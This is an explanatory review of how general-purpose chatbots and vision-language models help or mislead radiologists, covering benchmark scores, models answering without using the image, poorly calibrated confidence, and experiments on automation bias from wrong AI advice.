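# Chatbots as decision support in radiology: when general-purpose language models help diagnostic reasoning and when they mislead it

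## How a chatbot enters a radiologist's reasoning

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and report their conclusions to the doctor who requested the scan. Some of them now consult a general-purpose chatbot while they work. A chatbot is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT or Perplexity, built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to prompts. A general-purpose chatbot is one that its developers did not build for radiology. It can draft a letter, and it can also list possible diseases, with reasons for each, when a doctor describes a brain lesion.

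Only a minority of radiologists used chatbots for diagnosis in the most recent survey of radiologists on the subject. Of the 572 members of the European Society of Radiology who answered the 2024 survey *Impact of AI on radiology*, 21.7% used language models occasionally and 4.7% often. Of these 151 users, 17 used them for screening or diagnosis. Among US physicians of all specialties, 17% used AI of any kind for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*.

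Chatbots can do well on diagnostic tests, but we cannot infer a doctor's accuracy from the accuracy of the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a randomized trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. The model alone scored 92%, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups of physicians. They were not reading scans, so the figures do not carry over to radiology, but any study of chatbots in the reading room still has to deal with the gap between the model's performance and that of the physicians using it.

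### From image to diagnosis

A hypothetical 38-year-old woman has a brain MRI because of headaches. *Volumetric image interpretation in radiology* summarizes a model by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody in which a radiologist first glances at the image and forms a global impression, already influenced by what he expects. He then inspects particular parts of the image and tests them against learned patterns until he reaches a decision. In this woman's scan, the radiologist notices a cluster of tiny bright nodules just beneath the surface of the brain.

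Next, the radiologist describes the finding in words, noting its location, the number and shape of the nodules, and whether they take up contrast dye. From this description he draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings, ranked by how well each fits the image and the patient's age and symptoms. The candidates include multiple sclerosis, a slow-growing brain cancer, and multinodular and vacuolating neuronal tumor (MVNT), a benign growth that doctors usually leave alone. He then recommends the next step, which could be a repeat scan, a biopsy or a test for multiple sclerosis.

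A radiologist's report is an opinion. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes it as a clinical consultation whose conclusions usually depend heavily on the patient's circumstances, history and earlier scans. Brady divides reporting errors into perceptual and cognitive. Perceptual errors, 60–80% of the total, occur when the radiologist misses an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. Cognitive errors, the remaining 20–40%, occur when the radiologist identifies an abnormality but misjudges what it means.

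This division limits what a chatbot can do. If it receives only text, it can help with a finding that the radiologist has noticed and decided to describe. It cannot help with a nodule the radiologist has missed, and most errors are misses. Radiologists may also look at a nodule and dismiss it, which leaves them no reason to ask about it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the eyes never settled on the nodule. In about 25%, they rested on it for less than 600 milliseconds. In the remaining 45%, they rested on it for longer, but the radiologist still did not identify it correctly.

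A text-only chatbot therefore fits most naturally into the later steps, when the radiologist lists possible diagnoses, ranks them and chooses what to do next. Doctors can also consult one before any image exists, to decide which scan to request.

### Three routes into the chatbot

A radiologist can type a description of the finding, which may include the patient's age and symptoms, and ask the chatbot for the likeliest diagnoses. The chatbot's only information about the patient is then what the radiologist typed. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025), six radiology residents in Munich described difficult brain scans to Perplexity, running on GPT-4. The researchers had already marked each finding with an arrow, so the residents didn't have to locate it before describing it. Three radiologists later reviewed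 the chat logs and found incorrect or inaccurate descriptions in 9.2% of cases.

One resident described a malformation of blood vessels as outside the brain tissue when it was inside. Another asked about shrinkage of the whole brain when only one small, deep structure had shrunk. Omissions also caused problems, but the 9.2% does not include them. Without the age of a patient with spinocerebellar ataxia, an inherited disorder of coordination, the chatbot gave misleading suggestions such as atypical Parkinson syndrome.

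Even a defensible description can mislead the model. A resident examining a multinodular and vacuolating neuronal tumour (MVNT) called its position "juxtacortical", meaning next to the brain's outer layer. Radiologists use that word so often for multiple sclerosis that it pulled the answer towards that disease. A resident's mention of a kidney transplant, which was true but irrelevant to the diagnosis, had a similar effect. In such cases the model's answer may have been reasonable given what it received, and a test that uses expert descriptions would never reveal the problem. A later study by a Munich team, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, found that the model's accuracy rose with the experience of the person describing the scan.

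**The image itself.** A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so the doctor can upload the scan instead of describing it. Kim and colleagues expect this to change the interaction considerably. It avoids errors in the doctor's description, but the model can overlook the abnormality, report one that is not there, or find the right spot and misdescribe it. The rest of the answer may then be medically sound but based on a wrong reading of the image. The doctor can check that reading against the scan, provided he looks again instead of reading on. He also still influences the answer, because an MRI examination contains many images, and if he uploads only one, he decides what the model will see.

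Some chatbots search the web and cite the pages they use in their answers. Perplexity works this way, so the Munich residents were using two routes together, typing a description and getting back an answer with references. The responses cited 13.0 sources on average, and 72% of the sources were journal articles. Hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or contradict the information the model was given, still appeared in 11.5% of cases. Of the 13 hallucinations, nine misdescribed how a disease looks on a scan and four linked a disease to the wrong part of the anatomy. Kim and colleagues note that a reader cannot realistically verify so many references one by one.

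A chatbot may cite a publication that does not exist, one that does not support the sentence, or one that supports it but concerns a different kind of patient. In *On the utility of ChatGPT in conducting a literature review* (Buddenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues, 2026), a much newer model, GPT-5.2, summarized studies of a type of brain scan and drafted a review from the summaries. All the numbers in the summaries were correct and the draft's content was accurate, but some of its citations were wrong and others pointed to publications that do not exist. A radiologist therefore can't conclude that a claim is false because its reference is bad, or that it is true because the list of references is tidy.

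Some chatbot errors are harmless because they are obvious. When a resident in Munich asked for sample images of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection, the chatbot returned pictures of the prime minister of India. An incorrect description of how PML looks on MRI would be harder to catch, especially for a resident who doesn't already know what to look for.

### How a chatbot differs from imaging software

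Radiology departments had AI long before chatbots. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes how conventional imaging software supports a decision by marking suspicious areas or supplying a confidence score. Developers build and validate this software for one task, such as finding lung nodules on chest X-rays, and researchers can count how often its marks or scores are right.

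A chatbot accepts questions about any organ or disease, including ones on which nobody has tested it. It also gives written reasons for the diagnosis it suggests. The radiologist can check these reasons: if the chatbot cites a ring of contrast uptake, the radiologist can look for it. But unlike a circle marking a suspected abnormality on an X-ray, written reasons can also make a wrong diagnosis sound carefully considered.

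A chatbot's apparent accuracy also depends partly on how skillfully the user words the prompt. Two radiologists who describe the same scan in different words may get different lists of possible diagnoses, whereas a nodule detector will normally give the same image the same score no matter who uses it. *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, another study of residents reading brain MRI, tested a ten-minute tutorial on using the model. Afterwards, the residents phrased almost all their queries as specific instructions, and their diagnostic performance and confidence both rose.

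Both kinds of system can produce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes this partly to a preference for mental shortcuts and partly to a belief that the system's judgement is better than one's own. It cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort and when they had a favourable view of AI. The task was not medical, but radiologists in a busy reading room also have limited effort to spend on corrections.

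*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* divides the errors caused by automation bias into commission errors, in which a person follows an incorrect recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A chatbot could cause an omission error by leaving the correct disease off its list of possible diagnoses, so that the radiologist stops considering it. The same review argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation reduces the effort a doctor puts into finding an alternative. This effect is plausible, but only an experiment can show how large it is among radiologists.

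Persuasiveness is how strongly advice moves a reader's answer, whether or not the advice is correct. It is a broader idea than automation bias, which concerns wrong advice that the reader had the means to reject. Persuasive advice helps when it is right, and excellent advice is of little use if nobody follows it. A model can be accurate without being persuasive, and vice versa, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

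### Counting what happens to the reader's answer

Researchers usually measure the effect of assistance with a reader study, in which doctors ("readers") interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a large study of conventional software in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. They detected 96.8% of the clinically significant cancers with AI assistance and 94.3% without it. Because the cases are fixed and the researchers know the true diagnoses, they can attribute a difference to the assistance with some confidence. However, these conditions differ from ordinary work, where difficult cases are mixed with easy ones and doctors are interrupted.

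When the answer is a ranked list, researchers need a rule for calling it correct. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is ranked first, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first three. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was in the top three. They also gave 3, 2 or 1 points for a correct diagnosis in first, second or third place, and 0 if it was absent. If a reader ranks the right disease first but moves it to second after reading the chatbot's answer, their top-1 accuracy falls while their top-3 accuracy stays the same.

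Either rule gives an average, which can hide how the advice changed individual answers. To see those changes, a study has to record each reader's answer before and after the advice. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the reader was right or wrong before the advice and right or wrong after it.

| | Right after the advice | Wrong after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the advice** | Stays right | Harmful reversal |
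| **Wrong before the advice** | Correction | Stays wrong |

The woman with headaches, whose nodules are actually an MVNT, illustrates both changes. For a correction, suppose her radiologist first favours a slow-growing cancer and is about to advise a biopsy. He tells the chatbot that she has a cluster of tiny, bubble-like nodules beneath the brain's surface, with no contrast uptake, and it lists MVNT first. He compares the scan with published examples, changes his diagnosis to MVNT and recommends a repeat scan instead of a biopsy.

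Suppose a colleague reads the same scan and immediately thinks of MVNT. To check, she asks the same chatbot about "several juxtacortical lesions in a woman of 38". The answer lists multiple sclerosis first and correctly explains that the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesions are consistent with it. This leads to a harmful reversal, in which she abandons her correct diagnosis and advises tests for a disease the patient does not have.

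Accuracy after the advice equals accuracy before it, plus the share of corrections, minus the share of harmful reversals. Suppose a reader is right in 60 of 100 cases unaided. Advice that produces 15 corrections and 10 harmful reversals brings her to 65, as does advice that produces 5 corrections and no reversals. A study that reports only the rise from 60% to 65% does not show whether the advice led her to give up the right diagnosis for 10 patients or for none.

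Many studies do not record the reader's diagnosis before the chatbot is consulted. The Munich residents used the chatbot for half of their cases and an ordinary internet search for the other half, and gave only a final list of diagnoses for each case. Kim and colleagues could therefore tabulate only whether the chatbot's response and the reader's final list contained the correct diagnosis. The response contained it in 73 of 113 cases, and the reader's list included it in 60 of those. In the other 40 cases, readers found the diagnosis in 10 and missed it in 30. These counts do not show in how many of the 60 cases the resident already had the diagnosis in mind, or whether in some of the 30 a resident started with the right diagnosis and abandoned it because of the chatbot's response.

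## What the models get right on their own

In an early test from 2023, a group in Japan had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, diagnose 313 radiology cases on its own. The cases came from "Diagnosis Please," a quiz series in the journal *Radiology* that presents real cases with published answers. That version of ChatGPT could not process images, so the group typed in each patient's history and a written description of the findings. The chatbot's final diagnosis was right about 54% of the time, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Challenging Radiology Diagnostic Quizzes vs ChatGPT* (2023).

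ChatGPT's score depended heavily on the information it was given. Morton reports in *ChatGPT tested on case-based imaging quizzes* that its differential diagnosis was correct in 22% of cases from the history alone, 57% from the described findings alone, and 61% from both. Adding the history to the findings gained only four percentage points, so most of the useful information was in the description, and whoever wrote it had already spotted the abnormality and chosen the words for it. The Osaka group acknowledged that this wording may have raised the score. Results also varied by specialty, from 79% of 29 cardiovascular cases to 42% of 66 musculoskeletal cases.

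### What the image adds

Current models accept images, and researchers can measure how much an image helps by asking the same question with and without it. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images. In figures from the vendor OwnYourAI, images raised the newer Gemini 3 Pro's score from 74.3% to 85.3% on the Japanese exam, where radiologists score 65–83%. GPT-5.1 gained only three points, reaching 74.6%.

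A model can answer most of a radiology exam correctly without seeing the images because the questions contain many clues. One of the Japanese questions asked which of five listed brain tumors was most probable, so a model could rule some out from the wording, whereas a radiologist at work isn't given a list of possible diagnoses.

General medical exams show a similar gap. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 on 839 questions from Spanish specialty-entrance exams. The best score was 94.8%. But on questions linked to an image, the odds of a correct answer were about a third of the odds on other questions, even when the models received the image, and about a ninth when they did not. At those ratios, a model that answers 95% of questions without an image correctly would get about 86% of image-linked questions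 right with the image and 68% without it.

Interpreting images also seems to require a more capable model than interpreting text does. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (Erickson and Salehi, 2026) tested five models on seven radiology tasks at the Mayo Clinic. A small model performed nearly as well as models nine times its size on report text, but fell behind them on images.

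### Scores on difficult images

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 50 difficult cases, giving them an image and almost nothing else. The researchers uploaded the cases through the chatbots' ordinary websites in August 2025 and asked for the single most specific diagnosis, with no explanation. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. Among the chatbots, GPT-5 did best with 30%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

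Three months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues repeated the test with the same cases and prompt, and Gemini 3.0 Pro outscored the trainees. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that the model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. It correctly diagnosed a case of acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel disorder after failing to locate the appendix.

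The successor, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases, and its results came out in July 2026. Participants also rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses as many if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

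The gap in plain accuracy was much smaller, with Gemini 3 Pro close to the experts. Two models can have the same accuracy but very different scores. Suppose each gets 120 of the 200 cases right at full confidence, earning 10 points a case. If the first answers the other 80 wrongly at full confidence, it loses 10 points for each and finishes with 400. If the second answers 20 wrongly at full confidence and says "I don't know" to 60, it finishes with 1,000. Both are 60% accurate, but the first gives a doctor four times as many confident wrong diagnoses.

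Two other benchmarks from 2026 help show where the models struggle. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) splits the reading of a chest X-ray into stages: detecting an abnormality, judging and correcting its outline, and describing its features. The 14 models tested did adequately only at the first stage. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 real cases to seven leading systems and found that the models stopped reading an image at the first finding. When this happens, a doctor gets a correct answer about one abnormality and no hint of a second. The cases were chosen for features known to defeat pattern matching, so the test cannot show how often this happens in ordinary patients.

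### Showing the model where to look

If models struggle partly because they fail to find the abnormality, outlining it should help. Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, using mammograms from 179 women. Four models (ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark) read each examination with and without a hand-drawn outline of the lesion. Three radiologists read the same examinations without outlines. Both groups first saw standard mammograms alone, then together with contrast-enhanced ones, in which an injected dye highlights a lesion's blood supply.

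| Accuracy | Radiologists | Models without masks | Models with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or no biopsy, standard | 85.1–89.8% | 64.2–71.2% | 61.4–75.4% |
| Biopsy or no biopsy, with contrast | 87.0–92.1% | 69.3–81.4% | 74.0–82.8% |
| Benign or malignant, standard | 63.7–82.8% | 64.7–71.6% | 72.6–78.6% |
| Benign or malignant, with contrast | 81.9–88.8% | 67.9–77.2% | 72.6–81.9% |

The masks clearly helped most of the models estimate the probability of cancer, but did not significantly improve their biopsy decisions. On standard mammograms, Muse Spark and Sonnet with masks did not differ significantly from any of the radiologists in separating benign from malignant lesions.

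Tissue samples or long-term follow-up established whether a lesion was malignant, but the "correct" biopsy decision came from the ratings of two other breast radiologists. The biopsy rows therefore measure agreement with radiologists, which probably favors human readers. The masked models also had an advantage, because a person had found the lesion for them. The outline itself may have been a clue, since cancers tend to have more irregular edges than benign lumps. Masked scores reflect the combined work of a model and a human annotator, so a doctor who uploads an unmarked mammogram should expect performance closer to that in the middle column.

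### Right answers without the image

Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks whether it shows fluid around the lungs. The model correctly answers yes. It may have detected the fluid in the image, or it may have answered from the question alone, since people often ask about findings that are there. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two, because the answer counts as correct either way.

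Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models use the image by keeping the question fixed and changing the X-ray. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems that anyone can download. Five accepted both text and images, two received only the question, and one was a conventional image classifier. For questions about whether a finding was present, they swapped the X-ray first for one from another patient with the same correct answer, and then for one from a patient with the opposite answer. A model that reads the image should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

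LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question regardless of the image. Mistral Small 4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the finding changed and 13.6% when it did not, so the image affected its answers but the change in finding made little difference. Qwen3-VL did better, changing 48.4% when the finding changed and 25.7% when it did not. But it still kept about half of its originally correct answers when the new X-ray contradicted them, as did the other systems that used the image.

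Lotfinia and colleagues subtract the second percentage from the first, which gives Qwen3-VL 22.7 points. This difference equals the model's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 100, on the swapped X-rays. Sensitivity is the share of present findings it reports, and specificity is the share of absent findings it correctly rules out. A perfect reader would score 100, while a model that ignores the image scores zero regardless of how many of its answers are correct.

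The researchers also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three vision-language models that used the image then changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. They changed only 3.0% to 9.8% when a black rectangle of the same size covered a far corner instead, so the marked region mattered. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that a model ignored the image, because signs of disease can extend beyond the rectangle. Two radiologists who read the same covered images changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers.

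One of the text-only models, a version of MedGemma, had to guess without seeing the X-rays, yet it scored 55.3% on all the questions together, ahead of two models that received the images. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes. On questions that required the image, the best vision-language model beat it by only 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

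The comparison with human readers also depended on the mix of cases. On 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On another 80 X-rays, all with the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100%.

A correct answer reached this way is unsafe as advice because it would have been the same for a patient without the disease. Say a doctor puts the chance of fluid at 30% and consults a model that always answers yes. The answer is equally likely whether or not there is fluid, so his estimate should stay at 30%. If he believes the answer is based on the X-ray, he will treat it as a second opinion and raise his estimate. He will often be right, and he may come to trust the model more. The advice then fails for the patient whose scan contradicts what everyone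 expected, which is when the doctor most needs it.

A model's reasons can be wrong even when its answer is right. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an earlier study of clinical image puzzles in which more than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers had a flawed rationale, most often because the model had misread the image. A doctor who relied on such a rationale could make the right diagnosis but report a sign that isn't in the image.

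The paper's experiment did not include ChatGPT or any other leading commercial chatbot, so its percentages do not carry over to those products. The paper also cites a test on Italian medical questions that required an image. Replacing the image with a blank cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 27.9%, but that of three other models by only 2.4% to 8.5%.

### Self-rated confidence

A doctor who cannot tell how a model arrived at its answer might ask it to rate its confidence. These ratings help only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers rated at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

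In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this at Yonsei University in Seoul with three models that are now old, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 and Grok 4 from July 2025. Without any images, the models answered 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 radiology reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Another model graded the answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of the grades.

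Most of the safety-critical errors, meaning answers with clinically significant misinformation, came with a confidence of 8 or more. This was true of 106 of 113 such errors by GPT-4o mini, all 7 by Grok 4 and 16 of 26 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (These counts add up to 146, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 131.)

The models were not noticeably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so a doctor who trusted only the confident answers would have gained almost nothing. Grok 4 rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of all its answers. Among GPT-4o mini's high-confidence answers, 16.1% were inaccurate or incomplete, the same as its overall failure rate.

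Lotfinia and colleagues found the same weakness with images, measuring confidence as the probability each system assigned to its answer. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0%. Systems that used the image were, if anything, less confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region. In RadLE 2.0, several leading commercial models made many confident misdiagnoses, although Muse Spark 1.1 was comparatively good at identifying cases to hand to a human.

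*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model whose confidence ratings matched the accuracy of its draft reports poorly at first and much better after training for that purpose. Erickson and Salehi conclude that hospitals would need to calibrate a model's probabilities on local cases before using them in decisions. A doctor who uses a public chatbot gets probabilities that haven't been calibrated this way.

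Human confidence is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, describes a study in which professionals got about 37% of difficult X-rays right while remaining highly confident. An unsure doctor can seek a second opinion, but on the hardest cases both the doctor and the chatbot may be confident in a wrong answer.

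### The limits of quiz cases

Editors choose quiz cases because they are instructive, and such cases are often rare. A model that favors common diseases will do worse on them than it would in an ordinary clinic. One that recalls textbook rarities well may do better on the quiz, then suggest those rarities too often for ordinary patients. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these will happen.

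The model is also given a preselected image, so it does not have to find the abnormal one in a full examination. Datta and colleagues kept only cases with a single, unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the imaging provided, and excluded those with a broad differential diagnosis. These criteria make scoring fair, but they remove the cases in which a radiologist has most reason to consult a chatbot. The estimates are also rough because there were only 50 cases. The 95% confidence interval around GPT-5's score of 30% ran from 20% to 42%.

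Models may also have been trained on some of the "Diagnosis Please" cases, which appeared between 1998 and 2023, and on their solutions, so a correct diagnosis could be memorized. Datta and colleagues keep their cases private and ran reverse image searches to look for public copies. Sharma and colleagues released four of their 32 cases and held back the rest.

Even a clean test may not show a doctor which answers to doubt. García-Hidalgo compared how hard each exam question was for human candidates and for the models, and found a correlation of only 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. A doctor who checks the chatbot only on cases she finds hard will miss some of its mistakes on the ones she finds easy.

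## Wrong advice from earlier imaging software

Before researchers tested chatbots on radiologists, they tested what happens when imaging software gives wrong advice. The advice was a suggested rating, a short diagnosis or a mark on the scan. It came either from conventional software or from researchers who passed off their own suggestions as a computer's. These experiments set the pattern for the later chatbot trials.

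Many of these studies relied on planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers put into the advice on purpose to see whether readers catch them. Good software makes too few mistakes of its own for researchers to learn much from them in a small experiment. If it errs on 5% of cases, a reader who assesses 40 scans will see only about two errors. Planting errors lets researchers control their number and kind. Researchers can also give one reader correct advice and another reader wrong advice on the same scan, so that a difference in accuracy cannot come from one scan being harder.

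The most direct measure of harm from wrong advice is the share of initially correct readings that become wrong after the reader receives it. If readers receive wrong advice on 50 correct readings and change 20 of them to a wrong answer, the rate is 40%. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) used this measure on AI agents given planted false findings, in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. Most experiments with doctors have not reported it.

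### Wrong ratings on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale for breast findings. Categories 1 and 2 mean a normal scan or a benign finding. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to an early follow-up scan, while 4 and 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer and usually lead to a biopsy. A category is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* points out, but it is crucial in deciding what happens next, and a healthy woman whose rating moves from 2 to 4 may have an unnecessary biopsy.

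The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with each group's average experience, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
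|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category for two or three on average, and very experienced radiologists for five or six. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced group followed it more than the other two groups did. They were also less confident in their own ratings.

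The figures of 79.7% and 19.8% come from different mammograms, the first from those with right suggestions and the second from those with wrong ones. Neither figure shows how the radiologists would have done unaided, so the drop does not establish that wrong advice turned 60 correct answers in every 100 into errors. Right suggestions may have raised the first figure, and some of the errors made after wrong suggestions would probably have happened anyway, since about a fifth of ratings were wrong even when the suggestion was right.

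The results are also a limited guide to hospital practice because the system erred in 12 of 40 cases (30%), a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez notes, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. With that error rate, the inexperienced group's figures imply an overall accuracy of about 62%. If the system erred in only 5% of cases and these readers responded to correct and incorrect suggestions as they did in the study, their accuracy would be about 77%.

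However, radiologists might respond differently in practice than in the experiment. They may become wary after noticing several odd suggestions in one sitting, or stop checking after the software has been right for months. A single wrong suggestion could therefore do either more or less harm in practice.

In a later study at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues used the same error rate but also recorded unaided readings. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, once unaided, once with AI advice, and once with AI advice plus a heatmap (a colored overlay showing which areas influenced the software). Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the software's ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*,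 radiologists who saw the altered advice before making their own decision followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%).

In another 180 readings, the radiologists assessed the mammogram before seeing the altered advice. In 61 of these (33.9%), they made a harmful reversal, changing a correct rating to match the wrong one. Some of the 180 first ratings were presumably already wrong, so the radiologists probably gave up more than 33.9% of their correct ratings. Assessing the mammogram first did not fully protect them from bad advice, although Pesapane's team still suggests an initial unaided reading as part of a safer workflow.

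With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. That is a large improvement, but the readings with heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same mammograms twice. The heatmaps may also have revealed the planted errors. If the researchers changed the rating but kept the software's original heatmap, a reader could have noticed the mismatch. When software makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap may well match the wrong rating.

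### Boxes and look-alike cases

Explanations did much less to protect readers from wrong advice in an experiment on chest X-rays. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI assistant. Local explanations boxed the part of the image that supposedly supported the diagnosis. Global explanations showed similar images from earlier cases to indicate how the system had reached its answer. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays. They looked at each one without advice, then saw the assistant's diagnosis, explanation and stated confidence before giving their final diagnosis. Three quarters of the advice was correct.

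RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reported that physicians given correct advice were right in 92.8% of cases when they saw boxes and 85.3% when they saw similar images. With wrong advice, they were right in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, a difference that chance could easily explain. The boxes helped physicians use good advice, but neither explanation kept most of them from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

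The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, roughly reliance without verification, by how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice. Boxes produced more of it than similar images did, whether the advice was right or wrong. Some of that speed is harmless, because checking one marked area takes less time than comparing a scan with several others. It becomes risky when the real abnormality is outside the box. But physicians did about equally badly with wrong advice under both explanations, so the experiment does not show that faster agreement caused extra mistakes.

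The physicians seemed unaware of the difference. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on their confidence in the diagnosis or on how useful they found the advice. A hospital would probably learn very little by asking its radiologists which display they trusted too much.

An experiment that uses only correct advice cannot reveal this problem. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, another eight-case study, gave every physician accurate advice, with or without marks on the image. This design can show whether marks help a doctor recognize a correct diagnosis, but not whether they would make a wrong one harder to reject.

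### A computer's name or a colleague's

Doctors might follow wrong advice because they think computers are especially reliable, or because they tend to accept plausible advice from anyone. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, separated these explanations by changing only the stated source of the advice. In their study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was accurate for six of each participant's cases and inaccurate for two. Some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups also read that their source had a record of performing as well as experts.

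Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy among radiologists or the other physicians. Both groups were right far more often when the advice was accurate, by about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the other physicians. A doctor's stated distrust of AI is therefore a poor predictor of whether she will follow its advice.

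Gaube and colleagues randomly assigned right or wrong advice to the cases for each physician, so harder cases cannot explain the gap. But when the advice was wrong, they counted any disagreement with it as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. For those cases, the score measures how often physicians rejected the advice, and their true accuracy may have been lower.

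About 28% of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice and about 28% accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. These figures are weak evidence that some physicians were more easily misled than others, because each physician received wrong advice on only two cases. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would reject both and 25% would accept both by luck alone. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, significantly predicted who would be susceptible.

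Wrong advice made an especially large difference in two cases that tested known blind spots on chest X-rays, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. Physicians felt less confident when their final diagnosis was wrong, which suggests that some had doubts they did not act on.

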